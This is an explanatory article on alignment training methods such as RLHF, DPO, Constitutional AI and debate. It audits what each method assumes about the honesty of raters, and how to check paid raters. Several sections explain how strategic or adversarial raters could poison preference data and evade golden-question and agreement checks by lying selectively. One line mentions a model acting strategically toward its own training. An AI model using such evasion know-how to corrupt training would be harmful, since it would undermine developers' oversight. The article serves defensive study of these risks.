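# Hidden assumptions of honest participants in alignment training methods

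## How alignment training turns judgments into behaviour

Alignment training is the stage of building an AI model in which developers adjust its behaviour, such as what it answers, what it declines, and in what tone. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large model completing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia.

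To turn such a model into an assistant, developers need a signal of which answers are better, and no formula provides one for much of what people want from an assistant. Developers therefore collect reports from paid raters who compare answers, users who click a thumb up or down, and other AI models that grade answers. The training procedure uses these reports to change the model. Most procedures treat each report as a sincere judgment, but a record that a rater chose answer A looks the same whether the rater thought A was better, clicked at random, or had some private reason to want more answers like A.

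In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so training can use these checks instead of judgments. This method, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has grown fast. But preference training is still one of the three main parts of the process in Lambert's account, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) finds that the best-known form of preference training is still dominant for alignment.

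### From comparisons to scores

That form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that predicts the raters' choices by scoring each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for the language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments, on questions the contractors had never seen. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that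 this process aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning a comparison. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, or about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

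Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, shows that in the simplest case this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. Each recorded choice raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by an amount proportional to the probability that the current scores gave to the opposite outcome. Suppose answer a leads answer b by 1. That probability is 0.27 for another vote for a and 0.73 for a vote for b, so the surprising vote moves the scores nearly three times as far as the expected one. The two effects balance when 73% of the votes go to a. The formula has no term for why a rater cast a vote, so a false vote has the same effect as an honest one for the same answer.

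### From scores to a policy

The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers do not simply let it chase the highest score. A reward model is trustworthy only on answers that resemble the ones raters compared, and a policy under enough pressure drifts towards text that scores well for bad reasons. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the base policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base probability. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training maximises

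average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base)

and the policy that does this best has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the optimal policy because, for any policy, the quantity to maximise equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between that policy and the formula. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

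Throughout, β is the strength of optimisation. At β = 0, training leaves the base policy unchanged, and as β grows, the scores have more influence. For any two answers, the odds of a against b after training equal the odds before, multiplied by exp(β × (r(a) − r(b))). Suppose the base policy produces answer a 10% of the time and answer b 90%, and a scores 1 higher. The share of a rises to 23% with β = 1, 45% with β = 2, and 94% with β = 5.

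Suppose the two answers start out equally likely. At β = 1 the trained model produces answer a 73% of the time, exactly the rate at which raters preferred it, and at β = 5 it does so 99% of the time. Strong optimisation can thus make the model almost always give the answer that a majority of raters preferred, whatever their reasons, including a taste for flattery.

Actual training only approximates the formula. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the network in small steps, and Shapira and colleagues expect it to come close to the formula's result when it runs near convergence on a sufficiently flexible network. The formula is more reliable for predicting the direction in which behaviour will change than for predicting any given model's percentages.

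### Other ways to use a judgment

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the policy formula for the reward. If the best policy is the base policy reweighted by the reward, then the reward for an answer equals 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base policy's probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when the reward is put into the Bradley-Terry model, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs.

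DPO papers usually write β for the inverse of the quantity defined above. Their exponent is r/β, as in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A β of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to β = 10 here. Lambert also uses β as the coefficient of the penalty.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from votes that each mark a single answer as desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs of answers. Training raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones, measuring each change against how far the policy has moved overall from its starting point. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. They chose single votes because these are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than comparisons.

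With AI feedback, a model produces the preference data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed one version at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional AI*. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a constitution, a short written set of principles, and learns from the rewrites. A model then picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and those picks train a reward model, as in RLHF. Human raters still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a more recent variant that replaces the comparison with a checklist. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, one at a time, and a weighted sum of the verdicts becomes the reward.

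In debate, a human judges an argument between two AI models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that the models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the winner, and each model's training reward is its chance of winning. The judge has to follow the argument but does not need to know the answer. The method therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

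### Five kinds of participant

All these methods use reports from participants, who may be raters, users, AI graders or debate judges. Participants differ in whether they report what they believe and in whether their beliefs are correct.

An accurate participant does both. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source. The rater picks the second answer.

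A noisy participant is just as sincere but makes scattered mistakes. Near the end of a long shift, a rater misreads the two answers and clicks on Zuma. On the next pair, the rater may err in the opposite direction. Some scatter is normal even among screened and trained raters. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Biased but honest participants report what they think, but their judgments lean in one direction. For example, before Constitutional AI, Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions, and the assistant trained on their choices often refused controversial questions altogether. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues trace this problem to the crowdworkers' choices, which could all have been honest.

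A strategic participant misreports to gain money or influence over the model. For example, a rater might think an even-handed answer about rent control is better than a partisan one, but vote for the partisan one hoping that the finished model will take that side.

An adversarial participant supplies input intended to damage or redirect the model. For example, someone might join a pool of raters under several names and vote for every piece of code that contains a particular security hole.

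Strategic and malicious raters can cast identical votes, but they call for different defences. A strategic rater responds to incentives, so a developer may be able to change the payment, or the rule for combining votes, until voting honestly serves the rater better. A malicious rater will probably ignore the pay, so the developer has to limit how much any one participant can influence the result.

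The vocabulary of honesty fits AI graders and debaters less well, because honesty means reporting what one believes. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their own model, they could not infer what it believed, so they measured whether its statements were true instead.

### What averaging removes

Adding more raters, the common remedy for unreliable ratings, reduces their individual errors but not a bias they all share. One rater's verdict on an answer can be modelled as the sum of the answer's real quality, the shared bias, and an error specific to that rater. Averaging over n raters leaves the quality and the shared bias unchanged. If the individual errors are independent, their contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n, so a hundred raters cut it to a tenth of what it would be with one.

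Coordinated lying affects the average rating in the same way as a shared bias. If 5% of raters inflate an answer's score by the same amount, the average rises by 5% of that amount, whether there are a hundred raters or a million. Recruiting more raters reduces the effect only if it lowers the share who lie, as it does when the number of liars is fixed.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study of training on comparisons, reports that single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and that the most common verdict of three raters did so 77% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that independent mistakes would produce about this much improvement. If each comparison has a right answer, and every rater and researcher finds it equally often and errs independently, then 72% agreement between two people means that each is right about 83% of the time. The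 majority of three raters would be right about 92% of the time and should agree with a researcher in 78% of cases. But the calculation gives the same result if the "right answer" is a prejudice that raters and researchers share.

Testing a reward model on new raters also can't show whether it has learned good judgment or shared taste. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices were used in training. So the models had learned something general about these raters, but it could be either.

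The table below traces the judgments of four panels through the whole process. In each case, answer a's true lead is 1, and the panel is so large that chance doesn't affect the result. The last column assumes that both answers start out equally likely and that β = 5.

| Panel | Votes for a | Fitted lead of a | Trained policy's probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters vote sincerely on the merits | 73% | 1.00 | 99% |
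| Half of all votes are coin tosses | 62% | 0.47 | 91% |
| All raters share a taste worth 1.5 points to b | 38% | −0.50 | 8% |
| 40% of raters have agreed always to vote for b | 44% | −0.25 | 23% |

Coin tosses weaken the signal without reversing it, and a developer can make up for much of the loss by using a larger β. In the two lower rows, the reward model reproduces the votes perfectly but ranks the answers in the wrong order, so a larger β makes matters worse.

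Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, although real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One common repair gives each rater a reliability factor that multiplies the score difference. A factor of zero means the rater chooses at random, and a negative factor means the rater reliably picks the worse answer. But a single factor treats a rater as equally reliable on every kind of prompt, which is doubtful even for honest people. A rater with an agenda has good reason to judge nine hundred harmless pairs honestly and lie only about the ten that matter to that agenda.

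## Listing the participants and what each method assumes of them

An audit for honesty begins with a list of everyone whose reports can change the trained model. An auditor can ask four questions about any method:

1. Who supplies the input?
2. What does the method take that input to mean?
3. What could the supplier gain by falsifying it?
4. Who would notice?

A method usually depends on more groups of people than its name suggests. InstructGPT, for example, was trained with RLHF and relied on researchers and customers as well as raters. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The researchers accepted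 at most 200 prompts per user account, which limited how far a single account could skew the selection.

The gain in the third question can be small. If a false report carries no penalty and nobody checks it, saving a minute's reading may be reason enough to give one. The fourth question needs an answer for each report, because a particular lie can go unnoticed under general supervision. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons to save money, so there was usually no second judgment to contradict a false one.

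### Stated and implied assumptions

Some founding papers state their assumptions about participants, but others leave them implicit in the mathematics, where later users of the method can easily overlook them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, stated theirs clearly. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the one that better fitted a short description of the task. The algorithm treated each choice as the product of a hidden reward, using the Bradley-Terry formula with one amendment, a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted probability becomes

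P(a beats b) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

and stays between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are.

This amendment works well against slips. When a leads by 5, a stray vote for b moves the scores only about a ninth as far as it would under the plain formula. The amendment helps much less when raters coordinate their votes. Suppose every honest rater would choose a, but a fifth of the raters have agreed to choose b. Slips can account for wrong votes amounting to only 5% of the total, so the fitted lead is only about 1.6, as if an attentive rater would choose b one time in six.

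Christiano and colleagues state that raters make random errors, and the formula implies that these errors have no purpose. They make the same assumption when they interpret their results. On most of the Atari games, human feedback did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Often it only matched what the simulated rater achieved with 40% fewer labels. They suggested that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work might explain the difference. They did not mention lying, which is reasonable, since few people have a stake in how a computer plays Atari. But Ouyang and colleagues later used the plain formula, without the allowance for random answers, on prompts that sometimes touched on controversial subjects.

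Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, name two strong assumptions behind RLHF: that raters recognise good performance, and that the reward model faithfully represents their preferences. RLHF also depends on raters reporting their actual preferences, which connects the two assumptions.

Bai and colleagues set two conditions for AI feedback. The supervising model must keep pace in ability with the model it supervises, and it must remain "aligned with our intended goals and constraints". Both conditions concern the AI, but people still supplied much of the input. The researchers wrote 16 principles in a way they describe as ad hoc, and crowdworkers supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, while an AI supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The method implicitly assumes that the crowdworkers were sincere.

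Debate starts from the opposite premise, since each debater wants to win. Irving and colleagues say that only experience can show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting. They also say that debaters must be unable to forge the evidence they reveal, since a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody shows the coin. The judge is told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing, and the method implicitly assumes that the judge does so.

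The original debate proposal also assumes that the honest debater has enough computing power to make its case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the proposal required an honest debater to simulate other AI systems for an exponential number of steps, a number that multiplies with each increase in the size of the problem. An honest debater could therefore lack the computing power it needs.

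In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested a method that trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Dung and Mai describe the method as allowing for noisy labels, with the hypothesis that the strong model will still outperform its supervisor. Burns and colleagues found evidence for this, though not on every task. The effect grew when they added a training term that favours the strong model's own predictions, so the strong model also supplies input to its training. The method explicitly assumes that labels contain errors and implicitly assumes that nobody planned them. The implicit assumption matters because a strong model may see past scattered errors but can learn a consistent falsehood as a pattern.

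For user votes and DPO, the assumptions about people are almost entirely in the mathematics. Neither KTO, which learns from single votes, nor DPO has a term for a voter's motive. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, compare the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to a hidden ballot box. They warn that contributors who understand the rule can shape the result through their labels and their choice of comparisons. Choosing the comparisons requires no false labels. For example, the compiler of a public dataset could keep only the pairs in which honest raters preferred the answer that recommended a particular brand of painkiller.

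DPO also removes the chance, which developers have in RLHF, to examine the reward model's scores before they affect the policy. The equivalent scores in DPO exist only once the policy has learned from the data.

The table below lists the answers to the four questions for all six methods. "Stated" marks an assumption that the method's developers put into words, and "implied" marks one that follows from the mathematics or the set-up.

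| Method | Who supplies input | What the method takes it to mean | Gain from falsifying it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with paid raters | Raters, researchers who write instructions, customers who write prompts | Choices follow a hidden reward, with random slips (stated); raters have no agenda (implied) | The same pay for less work; influence over the model | Researchers, if they judge the same pairs or give them to several raters |
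| Training on user votes | Anyone who can use the product and vote | A thumb up marks a desirable answer (implied) | A model that favours the user's opinions or product | Often nobody, since only that user saw the conversation |
| DPO on public datasets | Compilers, their raters, and the models that wrote the answers | Each record is a sincere choice from a fair selection of pairs (implied) | Influence over every model trained on the dataset | Anyone who examines the records, though no one has the duty |
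| AI feedback with a constitution | Authors of the principles, the feedback model, raters for helpfulness | The AI supervisor keeps to the intended goals (stated); the raters are sincere (implied) | For whoever controls the feedback model, influence over a very large number of labels | People who read a sample of the AI's verdicts |
| Debate | Two debaters and a judge | Debaters want to win, and lying is harder than refuting a lie (stated); the judge rewards truth (implied) | For a debater, a win; for a judge, influence over both models | The opponent, if a debater lies; possibly nobody, if the judge does |
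| Training on a weaker model's labels | The weaker model and whoever trained it; sometimes the strong model | Labels contain errors (stated) that nobody planned (implied) | For whoever controls the weaker model, influence over the stronger one | Hard to say, since a disagreement could be either model's error |

The model under training is also a participant, and these methods generally assume that it doesn't act strategically towards its own training.

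### What counts as an honest vote

What counts as honest depends on what raters are supposed to judge under a given method. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have.

Raters in the role of extension decide cases as the designers would if they had time, and the designers may overrule them freely. Raters in the role of evidence tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Raters in the role of authority have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". Its votes count because of who cast them, and they can settle a question that has no correct answer.

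Whether a vote is honest depends on the rater's role. The strategic rater votes for the partisan answer about rent control despite thinking the even-handed one better. If the rater's job is to extend the judgment of designers who want neutrality, the vote misrepresents that judgment. If the vote is supposed to be evidence of which answer is better, it contradicts what the rater believes. But if the rater sits on a representative panel deciding whether the system should take sides, the rater is accurately reporting what they want. Misreporting in that role would mean, for example, demanding an extreme answer to pull the final compromise in one's own direction.

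Raters also need to follow instructions, as well as be sincere. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A conscientious rater could therefore choose opposite answers to the same prompt at the two stages. A rater who ignored the instruction and always chose the more truthful answer would be sincere but would spoil the data.

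Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under extension, partly because the researchers screened applicants for agreement with their own judgments, using a flexible cutoff of 75%. An earlier Anthropic project, which Coyne classes as evidence, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Jury learning, a 2022 method, falls under authority. It lets a developer choose which groups' judgments should decide an outcome, and in what proportions. The papers that introduced DPO and KTO fit any of the three roles because they largely take preference data for granted. An auditor who wants to know what counted as an honest vote in a public dataset therefore has to find the instructions its raters received.

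The role also determines which checks make sense. Comparing votes with the designers' own answers suits extension. Agreement between raters suits both extension and evidence about facts, because in each case raters should converge on a single standard. Coyne advises against both checks when raters represent a community's views or exercise authority, since people can legitimately disagree. On a representative panel, a saboteur may look just like a member of a minority, in which case the auditor can't filter out the saboteur without also removing the minority member.

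Many instructions don't specify the rater's role. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne notes that they could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often agree so little. They also make it hard to accuse a rater of dishonesty, because a rating that looks false by one standard may be a sincere application of another.

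Coyne's remedy is to collect separate judgments for separate qualities. Designers would set the tone, people with relevant knowledge would check facts, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and a representative panel would decide how to handle political controversy. This would cost more, and Coyne concedes that it doesn't settle how to weigh the results when they conflict. But each rater would have only one role, so the auditor would have one definition of an honest vote for each task.

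### Methods that fail together

In 2023, Casper and colleagues published a survey of RLHF's open problems and fundamental limitations. Later authors cite it for two of these: people can't accurately judge work far beyond their own abilities, and a model trained on an unrepresentative pool of raters leans towards those raters' views. Both problems arise even if every rater is honest.

Developers often respond to such weaknesses by combining several methods, so that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai illustrate the appeal with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, as often as one method alone.

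To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. These include sudden jumps in capability, and tasks for which checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. The analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. AI feedback and training on a weaker model's labels were vulnerable to the same five, and also to collusion between AI systems, so adding either to RLHF covers none of RLHF's weaknesses on this list. Debate was vulnerable to four of the five, and also to collusion.

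Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and changes it directly. By their count, the two would cover almost all of the seven conditions if they are compatible. Representation engineering also depends less on raters' judgments, although someone still has to choose the examples that define the concept.

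The seven conditions do not include dishonest raters. Dung and Mai come closest when they consider whether people might collude with an AI system during RLHF. They dismiss this possibility because, in standard practice, no small group has substantial influence over the feedback. InstructGPT does not fit that description well. If its 40 or so contractors shared the work evenly, any four of them supplied a tenth of the comparisons, most of which no one else labeled.

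The same reasoning about shared failures applies to honesty, so the auditor should count sources of judgment instead of methods. In Constitutional AI, the model that wrote and revised the first answers had already been trained with RLHF, and human comparisons also helped train the new reward model. A false pattern in the crowdworkers' votes could therefore affect the result at both stages. Debate can have the same weakness if a reward model trained on human verdicts replaces the judge, which Irving and colleagues suggest to save human time.

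Even a small shared source of failure can cancel most of the benefit of stacking methods. Suppose again that ten methods each fail 10% of the time, but that one percentage point of this comes from a corrupted pool of raters that all ten use. All ten then fail together at least 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as if they were independent. Adding an eleventh method that used the same raters would not reduce that 1%.

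## Checking the work of paid raters

When several training methods use the same pool of raters, checks on those raters protect all of the methods. Companies publish little about these checks, and much of what outsiders know about current rating work comes from journalists.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI now has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. Part of their job is to make the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who need correcting. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which drew on internal documents and interviews with contractors, found that OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT.

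The contractors are not allowed to use AI, but some do. Two of the three who described their OpenAI work to Cox said that people had lost their jobs over it, and one said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught", but nobody gave a rate. The reviewers who look for AI use are also contractors, and their written instructions forbid AI detectors on the grounds that they are unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and work finished very quickly, and they are not allowed to tell a suspect what made them suspect AI use. Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

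These signs are useful when a contractor has to write something. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on the one it picks leaves no wording to inspect, only a record of the time taken.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built preference data for reward models, found that people working with AI tools produced better data than people alone, particularly on questions with objective answers. It also found that different language models had strong biases as raters. When raters use AI secretly, the developer can't tell which judgments came from a machine. If hundreds of contractors consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and their agreement will look like evidence that the ratings are correct.

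A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that, to sabotage the training, they either chose at random or picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right for one person. If honest raters find the better answer 90% of the time, a saboteur of equal skill who always reverses the choice cancels out one of them. But we can't tell from one anonymous account how many others do the same.

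Scale AI, another large supplier of raters, had trouble with people who only wanted the pay. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme in which Scale's contractors trained Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's summary of the *Inc.* report, says that contractors submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT. A former manager said that one team had 800 spammers assigned to it at once, and that nobody verified the degrees the work required. Some spammers whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards detected and removed spam before anything went to customers. The documents and the reply are compatible, because a project can receive a lot of spam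 without any of it reaching the client. An auditor would have to inspect a sample of what Google received to find out how much got through.

People also trade the accounts through which raters work. Outlier, one of Scale's platforms, pays more in rich countries than in poor ones, so an account registered in Canada or Spain is worth money to someone in Kenya. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and account owners in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. They met people offering verified accounts for sale and others who worked on someone else's account for a share of the pay. One worker said a Canadian owner let him keep half. One man who managed a team said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. One seller took $100 from the reporters and delivered nothing. Outlier did not answer their questions directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification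 and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

When raters rent out their accounts, the developer no longer knows who is rating, and it counts forty accounts under one manager as forty independent raters. Someone who rents an account may still rate honestly, and may be better qualified than its owner.

### Questions with known answers

Most raters take a test before they start. A writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, received US$350 for seven or eight hours of preparation, which included reading long guidelines and taking an online assessment. An entrance test can't detect someone who stops trying afterwards, or who rents the account from the person who passed. Developers therefore also mix test questions, often called golden questions, into the ordinary work. Each is a pair of answers, and the developer already knows which one is better.

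Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for golden questions. The answer must be close to certain, because a careful rater may disagree about a close call. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only when they recognise a test. They used an existing reward model to select the pairs on which it was most confident. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human one on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. They suggest that experts then review the selection, which is sensible because a reward model trained on a corrupted pool could pass its errors into the test.

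They also ran an experiment with 90 raters, comparing hidden test questions with obvious ones that told the rater which option to select. For each kind, they compared how accurate raters were on their other work when they got every test question right and when they missed at least one. The gap was larger with the hidden questions, so these were better at identifying careless raters.

Suppose a test has 20 known-answer questions, each with two options, and a pass mark of 16. A rater who clicks at random passes 0.6% of the time. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time passes 96% of the time. The table gives the results for other raters and for a test of 100 questions with a pass mark of 80. These other raters can all find the better answer 90% of the time when they try.

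| Rater | Right on test questions | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0.6% | almost never |
| Guesses on half the questions | 70% | 24% | 2% |
| Guesses on one question in ten | 86% | 86% | 96% |
| Honest throughout | 90% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Always picks the worse answer | 10% | almost never | almost never |
| Lies only on a subject the test leaves out | 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

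The contractor who sabotaged everything would fail this test, but a saboteur who lies only on a subject the test doesn't cover would pass as often as the honest rater. Replacing one of the 20 questions with one on that subject lowers the saboteur's chance of passing only from 96% to 89%. The developer would need enough questions on each sensitive subject to score it separately, and would have to guess which subjects a saboteur might choose.

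Some honest raters also fail the test, and on a large project there can be many of them. If 500 of 10,000 contractors click at random and the rest are honest, about 497 clickers and 410 honest raters will fail, so dismissing everyone who failed would remove almost as many honest raters as clickers. If everyone who failed took a second test, about 494 clickers and only 18 honest raters would fail again.

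Raters can also adjust to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues analysed a contract that pays a bonus for passing. As the test gets longer, a careful rater becomes almost certain to pass and can take slightly less care, so effort falls towards the level needed to pass. In the table, nearly everyone who guesses half the time fails the longer test, but someone who guesses on one question in ten is more likely to pass it than the shorter one. The developer gets roughly the quality it tests for, so it has to set the pass mark at the quality it wants.

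The number of test questions needed depends on how much a person rates. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb: the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or about 32 for a thousand. It also warns that developers with few test questions end up repeating them, and workers then recognise and flag them. Poor security can expose confidential material too. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI kept project material in public Google Docs, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's work. Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them. A saboteur who has the test questions, or just a list of the subjects they cover, can tell where lies will go undetected.

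### Comparing a rater with others

When no answer is known in advance, the developer can compare a rater's choices with an expert's. This takes a lot of work when the answers are close in quality, because a careful rater and one who chooses at random then produce similar records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many choices an expert must inspect to tell a fully attentive rater from one who guesses some of the time. On three of four public datasets, the number was between 100 and 500 per rater, even under optimistic assumptions about the expert. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, it was far lower. For someone who rates a thousand pairs a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting several hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating, and would then need a way to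 check the experts.

Raters can share the work of checking if they are arranged in layers. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) describes a scheme in which a trusted supervisor checks the top layer of workers and each layer checks the one below. OpenAI similarly has contractors review other contractors' work. But the scheme applies to tasks with objective answers, and a reviewer who rejects someone's rating of two poems may only have different taste.

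Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper check, which is to show a rater some pairs twice. If a rater is careful on a share η of pairs and guesses on the rest, the two choices match with probability

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful rater has no stable preference. With δ = 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats the same choice 95% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. The developer needs neither an expert nor a right answer, and raters with unusual tastes don't suffer for them. But the formula assumes that a bad rater is an inconsistent one. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass easily, and so will a saboteur who always picks the worse one.

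Comparing raters with one another catches that saboteur, since two honest raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, while the saboteur agrees with them on only 18%. The comparison works much less well against selective lying. A rater who is honest on 990 pairs and lies on 10 agrees with others 81.4% of the time instead of 82%. Over a thousand pairs, chance typically moves an honest rater's figure by about 1.2 percentage points, twice that difference. The check also requires at least two raters to judge the same pairs, and in InstructGPT most comparisons had only one rater.

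### Estimating each rater's accuracy

The Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method from 1979, uses agreement among raters to estimate the right answers and each rater's accuracy together. A common procedure starts with the majority answer to each question and counts how often each rater matches it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters it estimates to be more accurate, re-estimates the raters' accuracy, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The model produces a confusion matrix for each rater, a table showing how often the rater gives each response for each correct answer.

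Suppose two answers are equally common and a rater is right with probability p whichever one is correct. The rater's vote then has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. A rater who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20. The method reverses this rater's votes, which makes them as informative as those of an honest rater who is right 90% of the time.

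Dawid-Skene can recover considerably more true labels than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of them adversarial. With five ratings per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4%. When mediocre raters replaced the two adversaries, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. These results come from simulated raters whose errors fitted the Dawid-Skene model fairly well, and from items that had a correct category.

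*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the model's two main assumptions, that each rater behaves in a constant way and that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. A saboteur who lies about only one subject violates the first, and the model's single confusion matrix for that rater then averages, say, ten lies with 990 honest votes. An organised group violates the second, and can then do more damage than it would under a simple majority vote.

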